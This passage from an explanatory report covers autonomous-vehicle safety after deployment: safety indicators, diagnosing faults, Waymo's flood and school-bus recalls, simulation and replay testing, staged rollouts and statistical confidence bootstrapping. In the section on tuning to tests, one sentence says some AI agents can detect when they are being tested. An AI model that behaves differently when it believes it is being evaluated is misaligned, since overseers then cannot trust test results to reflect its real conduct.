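A safety performance indicator is a more general kind of warning. It measures whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds, and someone must investigate if it reaches a set threshold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driverless trucks that run on motorways between freight hubs. Heavy snowfall is outside their ODD, so the safety case has to claim that a truck can recognise heavy snow and then stop safely. One indicator is the share of heavy snowfalls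 that the trucks fail to recognise. Another is how often an attempted safe stop succeeds.

If the threshold for missed snowfalls is 1 percent and the trucks miss 4 percent, they are driving in conditions for which nobody has shown them to be safe, even if none has crashed. The developer can't calculate the miss rate from the trucks' own logs, because a truck that fails to detect snow doesn't record any. Measuring it requires weather-station data or people reviewing camera images.

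A breach of the threshold starts a search for the cause. Depending on the result, the developer might narrow the ODD further, change the sensors or revise the threshold. Loba and colleagues expect that, early in a commercial service, many breaches will lead only to revised assumptions or thresholds. Such revisions are reasonable when the original number was a guess, but they also make it easy to remove a warning without fixing its cause. A developer should therefore have to show why the old threshold was wrong before loosening it.

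Regulators could use such indicators too. *In-use monitoring of AVs* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) proposed calculating them from vehicle data to help manufacturers improve and to compare automated vehicles with conventional driving. But Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes European monitoring of vehicles in use as still conceptual.

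### Finding the cause

Engineers usually begin diagnosis by replaying the log in a simulator with the same software release, to confirm that it makes the same mistake. A plain replay can't show what would have happened if the taxi had acted differently, because the recorded traffic doesn't react. If the simulated taxi brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind drives through it. For such questions, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the taxi, and it has to be realistic enough to trust.

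Engineers can rerun an incident in simulation, changing one factor at a time. Suppose a taxi failed to slow for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked van at dusk. If the taxi still fails in daylight but slows in time when the van is removed, the van matters and the dusk apparently doesn't. The method is less reliable when factors act together. If the taxi fails only when there is both a van and poor light, removing either one prevents the failure, and an engineer who stops after the first successful run will identify only one of the two factors.

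The next task is to find which part of the system went wrong. In the van example there are at least five possibilities.

- **Perception:** The software did not detect the pedestrian, or took the person for something else.
- **Prediction:** It detected the pedestrian but expected them to wait.
- **Priority between goals:** It expected them to step out but gave too much weight to keeping up speed or to the car close behind.
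- **Map data:** The map lacked the crossing, so the software did not expect anyone there.
- **Human procedure:** A remote assistant had advised the taxi that the way was clear.

Engineers can separate some of these faults by giving the software the correct result for one stage. If the taxi behaves well once it has the pedestrian's true position, the fault is probably in perception. If it still fails, they correct the prediction and try again. This works only if the system has intermediate results to correct. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model that produces explicit objects and road features alongside its internal signals. Engineers have far fewer places to intervene in an end-to-end network.

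Many incidents have more than one cause. Cruise's software made a perception error when it mistook the impact for a minor side collision. Its design then made it pull over, which is sensible after a minor side collision but dangerous with a person under the car. Better perception might have prevented the dragging, and so might a rule to stay put whenever the software had lost track of a pedestrian near the car.

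### Comparing the remedies

A developer who knows the cause can still respond in several ways. The speeds here are rough and assume the developer can update the whole fleet remotely.

| Remedy | Speed | What it reaches | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the ODD | Hours | All cars, in conditions that staff or the software can recognise in time | Less service, and the fault remains in the software |
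| Change a map or procedure | Hours to days | Particular places or staff tasks | Maps go out of date and staff make mistakes |
| Add a rule | Days to weeks | Every situation that fits the rule | The rule may misfire where its author did not expect it to apply |
| Retrain on corrected examples | Weeks or longer | Situations like the examples, including some that nobody listed | Driving may change anywhere, so testing has to be broad |
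| Change the hardware | Months to years | Cars with the new part | High cost, and engineers must adapt the software to new sensor data |

The quick remedies mostly keep the car away from a danger it still can't handle, so developers often apply one first while they work on a slower one. Waymo also did this with its freeway construction-zone fault. According to NHTSA, the company temporarily restricted freeway driving while it prepared a software update.

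A remedy can also be too specific. If a taxi drives into floodwater at a creek crossing, the company can remove that crossing from the map within hours. This prevents a repeat there, but the taxi could still drive into floodwater at another crossing. A broader remedy would keep taxis off all low-lying fast roads during heavy rain. A remedy for all such events would make the taxi recognise any water it can't safely cross and stop before reaching it, whatever the weather forecast.

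The class fix has more ways to go wrong than the patch, even though it sounds better. Taxis that stop for all standing water would also stop at puddles, sometimes with fast traffic behind them. To avoid this, the software has to judge the water's depth when the surface hides the road. Often the best a developer can do is release a patch on the day and a class fix some months later, provided the patch doesn't remove the pressure to complete the class fix.

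### Waymo's learning loop

Retraining has the most potential to fix a whole class of events, because a model can generalise from its examples. Waymo has published an outline of how it retrains its models with data from its driverless trips.

1. The Critic flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling the same situations and uses them to train the Driver, its name for the driving software.
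3. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if it passes the company's safety review.

Another loop runs entirely in simulation, where the Driver practises and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. It provides far more practice than the loop based on road data, but the road data includes situations that nobody thought to simulate.

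The outline does not explain how Waymo decides that an alternative is better. This is easy to judge when a car brakes harder than necessary, but at the edge of a flooded road, stopping, reversing and turning around each have dangers. Choosing the wrong example would teach the entire fleet the wrong behaviour.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to tell deep water from a wet road, the Driver may enter the water, the Critic may not flag the error, and the Simulator may depict the water as harmless. Waymo has some protection against such shared mistakes. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path, and the published loop includes feedback from riders and communities, who don't share the model's blind spots.

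### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The report does not cover what happened next, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* adds that the water swept the taxi into a creek.

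Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company also suspended service in San Antonio.

The restriction quickly reached every vehicle, but it did not change how a taxi would respond to a flooded road. In a letter of 11 May, published as *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the permanent remedy and required an amended report describing it.

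On 20 May, during a storm in Atlanta, another empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs. This account explains the failure, but it also shows that the remedy, a restriction based on forecasts and alerts, protects the taxi only from floods that are forecast or reported in time.

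The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* described the Atlanta incident as the failure of a software patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier. The recall documents instead date the change to 20 April, a month before the storm, and describe it as a restriction on where and when the taxis drove. The change still failed, but it was a stopgap rather than a new flood-detection system. An engineer who confused the two might abandon a detection method that nobody had yet tried.

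The cause is less clear than the recall report makes it appear. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The San Antonio taxi detected the water and slowed down, so its perception at least partly worked, and the likelier fault is in how the software judged the depth or weighed stopping against continuing. But an Atlanta passenger told the Journal-Constitution that her taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park and, about 15 minutes later, drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she was right about the speed, that taxi may not have recognised the water at all, in which case teaching the software to stop for floods it detects would not have helped.

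By 21 May, Waymo had paused service in five cities. These included Dallas and Houston, where it stopped before forecast storms arrived, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Tolomia also reports that the company was working on its flood-detection software. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week, according to the Witherite Law Group, a law firm that campaigns on traffic safety. That is little time to build and test a new way of recognising deep water, so the restored service probably still relied on restrictions.

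In late May 2026, the permanent remedy was still in development. It will have to work without a weather warning, because roads also flood in dry weather. When the Journal-Constitution asked how a taxi would respond to a burst water main, Waymo did not answer.

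## Testing a change before it is released

Suppose Waymo's engineers finish a flood remedy that lets a taxi recognise deep water without a weather warning and stop in front of it. Before releasing it, they have to find out whether the taxi stops for water it can't cross, whether it still drives through puddles, and whether some unrelated part of its driving has become worse. Recorded data, simulation and real driving each provide part of the answer, but each can also make a release look safer or more dangerous than it is.

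### The regression suite

For this remedy, the regression suite would include the flooded roads in San Antonio and Atlanta, variations with deeper or muddier water, and thousands of scenes unrelated to water. A suite is very good at detecting old faults that have come back. But a perfect score is weak evidence about how the system will handle new situations, because the developer chose the scenarios from known situations and rejected the releases that failed them.

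Easy scenarios also inflate the score. If any competent release passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios, a good release and a mediocre one will both score at least 99 percent. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo guards against this. Its staff vary the reaction time of the NIEON model driver and check whether the failure rate clearly changes in each group of scenarios. If it doesn't, they can't use that group to tell a good driver from a worse one, so they add scenarios.

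A test suite that grows after every incident eventually takes too long to run in full. If the software has separate modules, engineers can work out which ones a change affects and test only those. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists this impact analysis, along with regression testing and a revised safety case, among the steps for changing a vehicle after deployment. But its case study is a system from the British company Wayve in which one neural network does all the driving, and with such a network it is hard to rule out any test in advance.

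Another approach is to rank the tests by how narrowly the old release passed them. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tried this on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, with seven vehicle models and 22 road scenarios. Their full suite of 224 tests takes 59 hours to run. In the cruise-control tests, the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one in front. A test in which the gap never fell below 25 metres has a margin of 5 metres, so it runs before a test with a margin of 30. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of how early a test order finds the failures, this ranking averaged 0.74, against 0.69 for the best earlier method and 0.49 for a random order. The earlier method found the first failure sooner.

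The engineers can also skip tests. If the seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, the method runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies its result to the other six. How similar they must be depends on a threshold that the engineers choose. At the loosest setting, only one vehicle runs in each scenario, with these results for five trial updates:

| Update | Tests that fail after it | Failures missed | Time saved |
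|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control may use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 4 of 15 hours |
| Cruise control follows more closely and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 1 | 4 of 15 hours |
| Lane keeping may use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 6 | 3 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 3 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping underestimates bends | 7 of 91 | 0 | 3 of 9.5 hours |

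Averaged over the five updates, the method found 79 percent of the failures and saved 3.3 hours, but it missed most of the failures after the fourth update. A stricter threshold missed no failures after the two cruise-control updates, though it saved less time. But engineers can't know beforehand which kind of update they have. Most of these updates also severely impaired the controllers, whereas a real candidate release would probably fail far fewer tests, and one failure among 224 tests is easier to miss than 46. Running the tests in a better order has almost no downside if the developer still runs them all, but skipping some to save four hours seems hard to justify for a driverless taxi.

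### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new release and compare its output with the old release's. Replay is cheap and exactly repeatable, and it uses real images of roads. It is a good way to check whether the software now recognises the water in the San Antonio recording, and how often it mistakes a puddle for deep water in thousands of others.

Recorded traffic doesn't react, so a recording stops being a fair test once the new release drives differently from the old one. If the old release passed a cyclist at 12 metres per second with a car 15 metres behind, and the new one slows to 8 metres per second, the recorded car hits the simulated taxi in under four seconds.

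The same flaw can make a release look better than it is. If a recorded driver gave way because the old release was already well into a junction, that driver will also give way to a new release that arrives later and pushes in. The recorded images will also be wrong if the new release steers the taxi three metres further left, because the cameras recorded the road only from the path the taxi actually took.

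Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how collision counts change when the surrounding traffic can react to the tested system. They rebuilt recorded scenes in a 3D simulator and ran four driving systems through them, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Over 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested system's fault fell from 195 with replayed vehicles to 9 with reactive ones. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the tested system. Collisions that were the system's own fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues conclude that replay undercounts at-fault collisions, but the rise was not statistically significant.

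Replayed traffic is still a reasonable way to compare research models on equal terms. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a driving model with reactive traffic but tests it with replayed traffic, because with reactive traffic the test results would also depend on the quality of the simulated drivers. *DriveE2E* (2025) compromises by keeping the other road users on their recorded paths while giving the tested car newly simulated images. Both methods are poorly suited to testing a flood remedy, which is meant to make the taxi stop where the old release drove on, because the recorded road users would not react to the stop.

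### Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulator computes new sensor data after every move the taxi makes and simulates how other road users respond. Engineers can have the taxi stop at the edge of a flood with a lorry close behind, see whether the lorry stops in time, and repeat the scene at fifty different speeds without endangering anyone. The result depends on how realistically the simulator models the lorry driver and the water.

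*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated tests of automated driving differ from reality. A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence. One that introduces its own failures makes engineers waste time on faults the real car doesn't have. More than half of the studies compare simulated results directly with real ones, but it is much less clear which differences change whether the system passes a test. Only 61 studies report more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour, and even that does not show that an error in one caused an error in the other.

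Seemingly minor details of a test can change its outcome. *RECAST* (2026) reports different outcomes for the same driving system when only the rendering of another vehicle changed. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simpler vehicles, about half of the runs changed from collision to no collision or vice versa. They have not tested whether their own traffic behaves like real drivers.

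*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is an early direct check of whether simulation results hold on a test track. The researchers simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied the timing in 1,294 runs, of which 2 percent were unsafe, then repeated seven of the cases on a track with a dummy. Cases that had been unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track, and five of those runs were unsafe, including one collision. Cases that had been safe in simulation were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe. In the other, the centre of the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulator was therefore good at finding danger, but 15 runs are too few to rely on its safe results, because one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of around 30 percent.

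*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip company NVIDIA, compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes, 138 at intersections and 75 on bends. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

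Cheap simulations can then sharpen an estimate from expensive real drives. If *n* real drives have simulated twins and there are *k* further simulations, the variance of the estimated average shrinks to a fraction

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

of its former size, where *ρ* is the correlation. With 138 real drives, 781 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.995, the fraction is about 0.16. In practice Luo and colleagues got 0.17, which made the 138 drives as informative as about 800. When they tried the method on a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the raw simulations were almost useless.

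The driving result is encouraging, but it concerns averages, not rare severe events. All the drives also used the same driving policy, so the result doesn't show that the simulator would still match reality after an update. A simulator can also correlate highly with reality without being accurate. One that always doubled the distance to a cyclist would correlate perfectly, and engineers who relied on it alone would approve dangerously close passes.

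For a developer choosing between releases, a more useful test of a simulator may be whether it leads to the right decision. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robots, mainly checks whether a simulator ranks systems in the same order as real trials do, and whether the systems fail under the same conditions in both.

Waymo checks its simulator before each launch of driverless service. According to Kusano and colleagues, staff run about 70 scenarios on a closed course with the same candidate software as in the simulator. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track, and in most runs the simulated taxi must be level with or ahead of the real one. These requirements bias the simulator towards false alarms, which are safer than missed collisions. However, the collision check compares only totals,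 so a simulator that missed five real collisions and produced six false ones would pass. Staff can also run these tests only with targets that the taxi can safely hit, such as mannequins, so simulated crashes with other cars remain unchecked.

### Real vehicles and shadow mode

A closed-course trial involves real brakes, wet tarmac and delays between the computer and the wheels. Waymo could flood a stretch of track to a known depth and send the taxi towards it at several speeds. Such trials are slow. For the 2020 pedestrian study, eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day on about 25 runs. One successful run proves little, because results can vary widely between runs of the same test. In one case, the smallest distance to the dummy ranged from 3 to 14 metres.

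Road tests with a safety driver add situations that nobody planned, but they cover too few miles to include most of the rare ones. When the driver intervenes, for example by braking at the water's edge, engineers don't learn whether the taxi would have stopped by itself, so they have to simulate what would have happened. These tests can also still endanger the public. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian.

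In shadow mode, the new release runs on cars in service and computes decisions from live sensor data while the old release drives. Engineers can therefore test the new release over a whole fleet's mileage without adding risk on the road. Suppose that in one rainy week the flood remedy would have stopped taxis 500 times, and reviewers find that 480 of those stops were for puddles the taxis crossed without trouble. The engineers would know that the remedy was not ready before it had stranded any passengers.

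Shadow mode has the same weakness as replay, because the old release determines what the car's sensors detect next. Engineers can reliably see where the two releases first disagree, but not how the new release's manoeuvre would have unfolded. They can also miss faults that build up slowly. If the new release steers slightly towards the kerb, the old one keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the drift never develops.

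### Comparing the old release with the new one

Suppose both releases run the same 10,000 simulated scenarios. The new one fixes 60 failures and introduces 40.

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release passes** | 9,660 | 40 |
| **Old release fails** | 60 | 240 |

The pass rate rises from 97.0 to 97.2 percent. To judge whether this could be luck, engineers can ignore the 9,900 scenarios in which the releases agree. If neither release were better, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The expected number of fixes would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 fixes is two standard deviations above it:

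*z* = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time (4.6 percent by the normal approximation, 5.7 percent by exact calculation). Using the same scenarios for both releases makes the comparison far more sensitive. If each release had run its own random set of 10,000 scenarios with the same pass rates, *z* would be only about 0.8.

The new release is probably better on average, but it fails in 40 situations that the taxis used to handle. If all 60 fixes were for needlessly hard braking and three of the new failures were collisions with pedestrians, the higher pass rate would be a bad reason to release it, because the pass rate counts every failure equally, however severe.

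Developers can therefore add a blocking rule that stops a release if there is any new failure in a severe scenario, until someone has examined it. Waymo's collision tests provide some of this protection. Kusano and colleagues describe a separate count of events likely to cause serious injury, with a stricter threshold for children on foot. But Waymo also scores this count by group of scenarios, so a fix in one scenario could still offset a new severe failure in another.

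If a release fixes 20 severe failures and introduces one, an absolute rule against new severe failures would reject it and leave the more dangerous version on the road. It makes more sense to require named people to decide what to do than to reject the release automatically. They might fix the new failure first, or release the new version but keep it away from places where that failure could occur.

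The tally also leaves out how often each scenario happens. If each of the 60 fixed situations occurs once every 10 million miles and each of the 40 new failures once every million miles, the update prevents 6 failures per million miles and causes 40. Kusano and colleagues note that Waymo's collision scenarios are not weighted by frequency, so the company does not use them to estimate a crash rate.

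Some of the 40 may not be real regressions, because simulators don't always give the same result twice. When Li and colleagues reran an unchanged system, at least 5 percent of outcomes flipped, which would mean at least 500 flips in 10,000 scenarios without any update. Waymo's simulator varies less: in about ten repeats with unchanged software, the collision score for a group of scenarios moved by no more than 1.5 percent of the group's size in 95 percent of cases. That variation is still larger than the 0.2-point gain in the example, although chance matters more in the smaller groups. Engineers should rerun all 100 changed scenarios many times with both releases and find the cause of any pedestrian collision, even if it happens in only one run out of 20.

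### When developers tune to the test

A test set loses value each time developers use it to choose what to release. Suppose engineers test 20 candidates on the same 1,000 scenarios, and each has a true pass rate of 90 percent. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 20 scores is typically nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score about 91.8 percent despite being no better than the others. On new scenarios, it will score about 90 percent.

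When engineers study failed scenarios and adjust the software until it passes them, they widen the gap between test results and performance on the road, because the changes may help in those scenarios and little else. This is acceptable in a regression suite, which is meant to keep old faults from returning, as long as nobody treats its pass rate as an estimate of performance on the road.

For that estimate, developers can hold out some scenarios that the engineers who build the release never see. These scenarios also become less reliable with repeated use. Even if engineers see only the score, over many attempts they can select changes that raise it. Once they have studied a failure, that scenario is no longer unseen, so it should move to the regression suite and a new one should replace it.

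A better protection is to sample new scenarios for every candidate, either by taking them from recent driving or by varying speeds, positions and timing within realistic ranges. The old and new releases should both run the new sample, so that harder scenarios aren't mistaken for a worse release. Keeping the ranges realistic is difficult, because software that searches for dangerous cases can produce traffic that no one would meet on the road.

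New scenarios don't help if the simulator is wrong, because developers can tune the system to its errors too. If simulated drivers always brake for a taxi that pushes in, a release that pushes in often will score well on every scenario. Waymo's Critic, which also evaluates simulated drives, could introduce a similar bias. AI agents pose a further problem because some models can detect that they are being tested.

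Engineers can check a simulator by writing down its predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Suppose it predicts that failures to yield to cyclists will fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000 encounters, but over many encounters on the road they fall only to 8. If the simulator keeps overstating improvements like this, engineers should discount its predictions and look for what it gets wrong. Even with an unbiased simulator, they should expect a release to do somewhat worse than predicted, because a version chosen for its high score probably got that score partly by luck.

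### How developers decide that they have tested enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test and decide. None of the nine worked in the United States, and the researchers found seven of them through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

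The interviewees chose tests according to the function, the operating conditions and the evidence they lacked, rather than in a fixed sequence, and often went back to simulation after a road test. One described occasional critical failures that nobody can reproduce on demand, which makes it hard to confirm that a fix has worked. Another said that a model can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on the vehicle's computer. The final tests should therefore use the version that will run in the cars.

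None of the companies had a universal threshold for release. To decide on a release, the interviewees combined requirements set in advance, measures of performance and coverage, mileage, certification results and engineering judgement. Two said that time and resources also affect how much testing they do. The interviewees had practical ways to collect more scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but reported no generally effective way to decide what is "safe enough" or when the scenarios cover enough of real traffic.

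There is no common threshold for sufficient testing, which is understandable because a parking function and a driverless taxi need different evidence. But without one, a company under pressure can decide afterwards that whatever it has tested is enough. Setting the criteria before the results come in, as one interviewee described and as Waymo's Safety Board does, partly guards against this. Another interviewee described releasing in phases, each with a mileage target, so that some of the evidence comes from the road after the release has begun.

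## Releasing a change in stages and with permission

When a release goes out in phases, a fault missed in testing reaches only a few cars at first. The developer has to decide how large the first phase should be, how quickly later phases should grow and what should stop the rollout. In some countries, an authority must also approve certain updates before they go out.

### From the first cars to the whole fleet

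Companies often open a new service to their own staff first. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Waymo's driverless trips in Denver were for employees only in July 2026, and the company expected to admit the public later that year. It had planned the same order for freeway rides in Phoenix, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*. Once a service carries the public, updates go first to a small group of cars, called canaries after the birds miners used to detect gas.

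*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing fleets of autonomous systems, would let an update enter a rollout only if it has a valid digital signature, results from the regression suite and an approved starting version. The starting version matters because engineers may have tested release 13 only as a replacement for release 12. A car still running release 11 would then need release 12 first.

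For a fleet of 3,000 taxis that together drive 2 million miles a week, the rollout might then go as follows.

1. Staff install the release on a handful of cars and ride in them for a few days.
2. For a week, 150 taxis (5 percent of the fleet) carry the public with the new release and cover about 100,000 miles. The other taxis keep the old release, so engineers can compare the two in the same week's weather and traffic.
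3. Engineers check hard braking, near misses, strandings and requests for remote assistance against limits that they wrote down beforehand.
4. If the results are within the limits, half the fleet gets the release, and the rest gets it a week later.

A serious event, such as a collision with a cyclist, should pause the rollout until engineers know whether the new release contributed to it. For minor events, the developer needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the old release brakes hard 20 times per 100,000 miles and the canaries drive that far each week. If the new release brakes hard at the same rate, the canaries will have 33 or more hard brakes in only about one week in 200, so 33 would be a sensible threshold. If the new release is clearly worse than the old one, it makes sense to roll it back, because a pause would leave it on the cars that already have it.

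Engineers who check the numbers every day need stricter limits. Ten independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which adapts staged release to robots, cites existing software tools that can start a rollback automatically. These tools use sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checking.

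A small first stage is likely to catch only common faults. If an update causes a failure every 50,000 miles on average, the 150 canary vehicles will have about two failures in the first week, with a 14 percent chance of having none. If the update causes a failure only once in a million miles, the chance of having none that week is 90 percent.

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 introduced a fault when it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some taxis that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. According to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had broadly deployed the release by mid-September, before the first known case on 22 September. A longer first stage would help with such a fault only if the first vehicles to receive the release met enough school buses, and they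 would meet hardly any during the school holidays.

### Hotfixes and rollbacks

On the normal schedule, developers bundle many changes into one candidate and run the full set of tests on it. A hotfix should contain as little as possible, so that engineers can work out its effects quickly. Waymo's Field Safety Committee chose a hotfix for the school-bus fault on 30 October 2025, and the company installed it between 5 and 17 November. Of the 56 days between the first known case and the last installation, 38 passed before the committee decided.

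Waymo released even this urgent repair in stages. It knows of 12 police citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, when some taxis probably had not yet received the update. A faster rollout might have prevented that last citation, but it would also have exposed every taxi at once to any mistake in the hotfix, which included other changes to how the taxis behave around school buses.

Engineers also have to copy a hotfix into the next scheduled release. If they started building that release before anyone knew of the fault, shipping it without the hotfix would bring the fault back.

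Rolling back a bad update can bring back a known fault, even though the old release has a record on the road. If Waymo's hotfix had made taxis brake dangerously, a return to the October software would have had them driving past school buses again. A release from before 20 August would have avoided both problems but undone every other repair since then. The older the release, the less likely it is to fit the current maps and sensors. If a company has since changed its map format or replaced a lidar, nobody may have tested the old software with the new format or sensor.

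A fleet with several kinds of car needs a separate rollback package for each. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) reports a laboratory trial of two vehicle variants with different control units. Each variant fetched its own stored package and returned to its earlier software. The trial tested installation but not driving, so it does not show whether the restored version would still be safe on the road.

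Rolling back to an earlier release does not help if that release has the same flaw. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness was probably years old and a rollback of a few weeks would not have removed it. The temporary freeway restriction was therefore the better stopgap.

### Confidence bootstrapping

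Release stages of 5, 50 and 100 percent are mostly a convention. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much more operation a safe record can justify, starting with aircraft.

An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights might take place before certification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that statistics alone cannot justify extrapolating from the test flights to the lifetime total. But the certifier at first needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If no failure occurs in those months, they provide evidence for the following six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

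The argument needs some initial confidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If *p* is the probability of that, and *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the probability of *n* flights without a failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the software is free of dangerous faults can therefore be at least 90 percent sure that it will not fail dangerously, however many flights there are. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis to explain how aircraft certification already works, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

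Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied the idea to autonomous vehicles. Suppose a fleet has completed some amount of driving without a mishap and the developer wants to do *k* times as much again. The probability that this will also be free of mishaps is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*]

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period. Nobody knows *x*, so the method takes the value that gives the lowest probability. A frequent fault (*x* near 0) would have shown itself already, and a very rare one (*x* near 1) will probably stay hidden a while longer, so the worst case lies in between. For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, it is at *x* ≈ 0.61, and the probability is about 0.90.

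An assessor who starts 80 percent confident can be 90 percent confident in three times as much driving as the fleet has already done. In Bishop and colleagues' example, each test car drives 10,000 km a month.

| Month | Cars | Mishap-free car-months so far | Further car-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months will last 4.3 months. The first month has no earlier record to support it and relies on the 80 percent alone.

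Few people would be 80 percent sure that a machine-learned driver is perfect. In the example, the assessor is 80 percent sure only that it has no more than one accident per 100 million km, which is close to the human average. For the first 100 car-months or so, the difference between that rate and perfection hardly matters, because a car with that rate would have only a 1 percent chance of an accident in that much driving.

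Suppose one of the nine cars causes an accident at the end of month 3, when the fleet has driven 130,000 km. A car as good as the assessor hoped would have had about a 0.13 percent chance of an accident over that distance. If the alternative is a car that averages one accident every 130,000 km, the initial 80 percent confidence falls to just over 1 percent, and the 39 car-months are no longer supported. Bishop and colleagues think this total loss of confidence is reasonable so early in a fleet's life.

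The developer can repair the fault and start again, but probably more slowly. If the assessor is only 67 percent confident in the repaired version, *k* falls to 1, and a safe record supports only as much further driving as the fleet has already done. The fleet can then run 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 cars in successive months, and it won't be back to nine cars until the sixth month.

Once a fleet has driven so far that even a safe system would have had accidents, a single accident is much weaker evidence that the system is unsafe. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that confidence in a fleet can still approach certainty over long operation, even if some failures have occurred.

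A developer can also use the calculation to determine how fast production may grow. If new cars enter service at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time. A record that supports *k* times as much further driving then supports only √(*k* + 1) − 1 times as much further calendar time. With *k* = 3, a one-year record supports one more year if the fleet keeps growing steadily, compared with three more years for a fleet of constant size.

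Confidence in a larger expansion depends almost entirely on the initial belief. To be 90 percent confident about a hundred times as much driving as the record contains, the assessor must have been 89 percent confident before the first car set out. In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argued that bootstrapping on test driving exposes other road users to undue risk, and that the phased release of updates has the same problem. He proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead, which would presumably make each expansion depend on whether the claims in it had held up, and not just on the absence of crashes. The example supports him to some extent, because the 80 percent is a judgement, and if it is wrong, the error will first show up as harm to people on the road, though small steps limit how many are affected.

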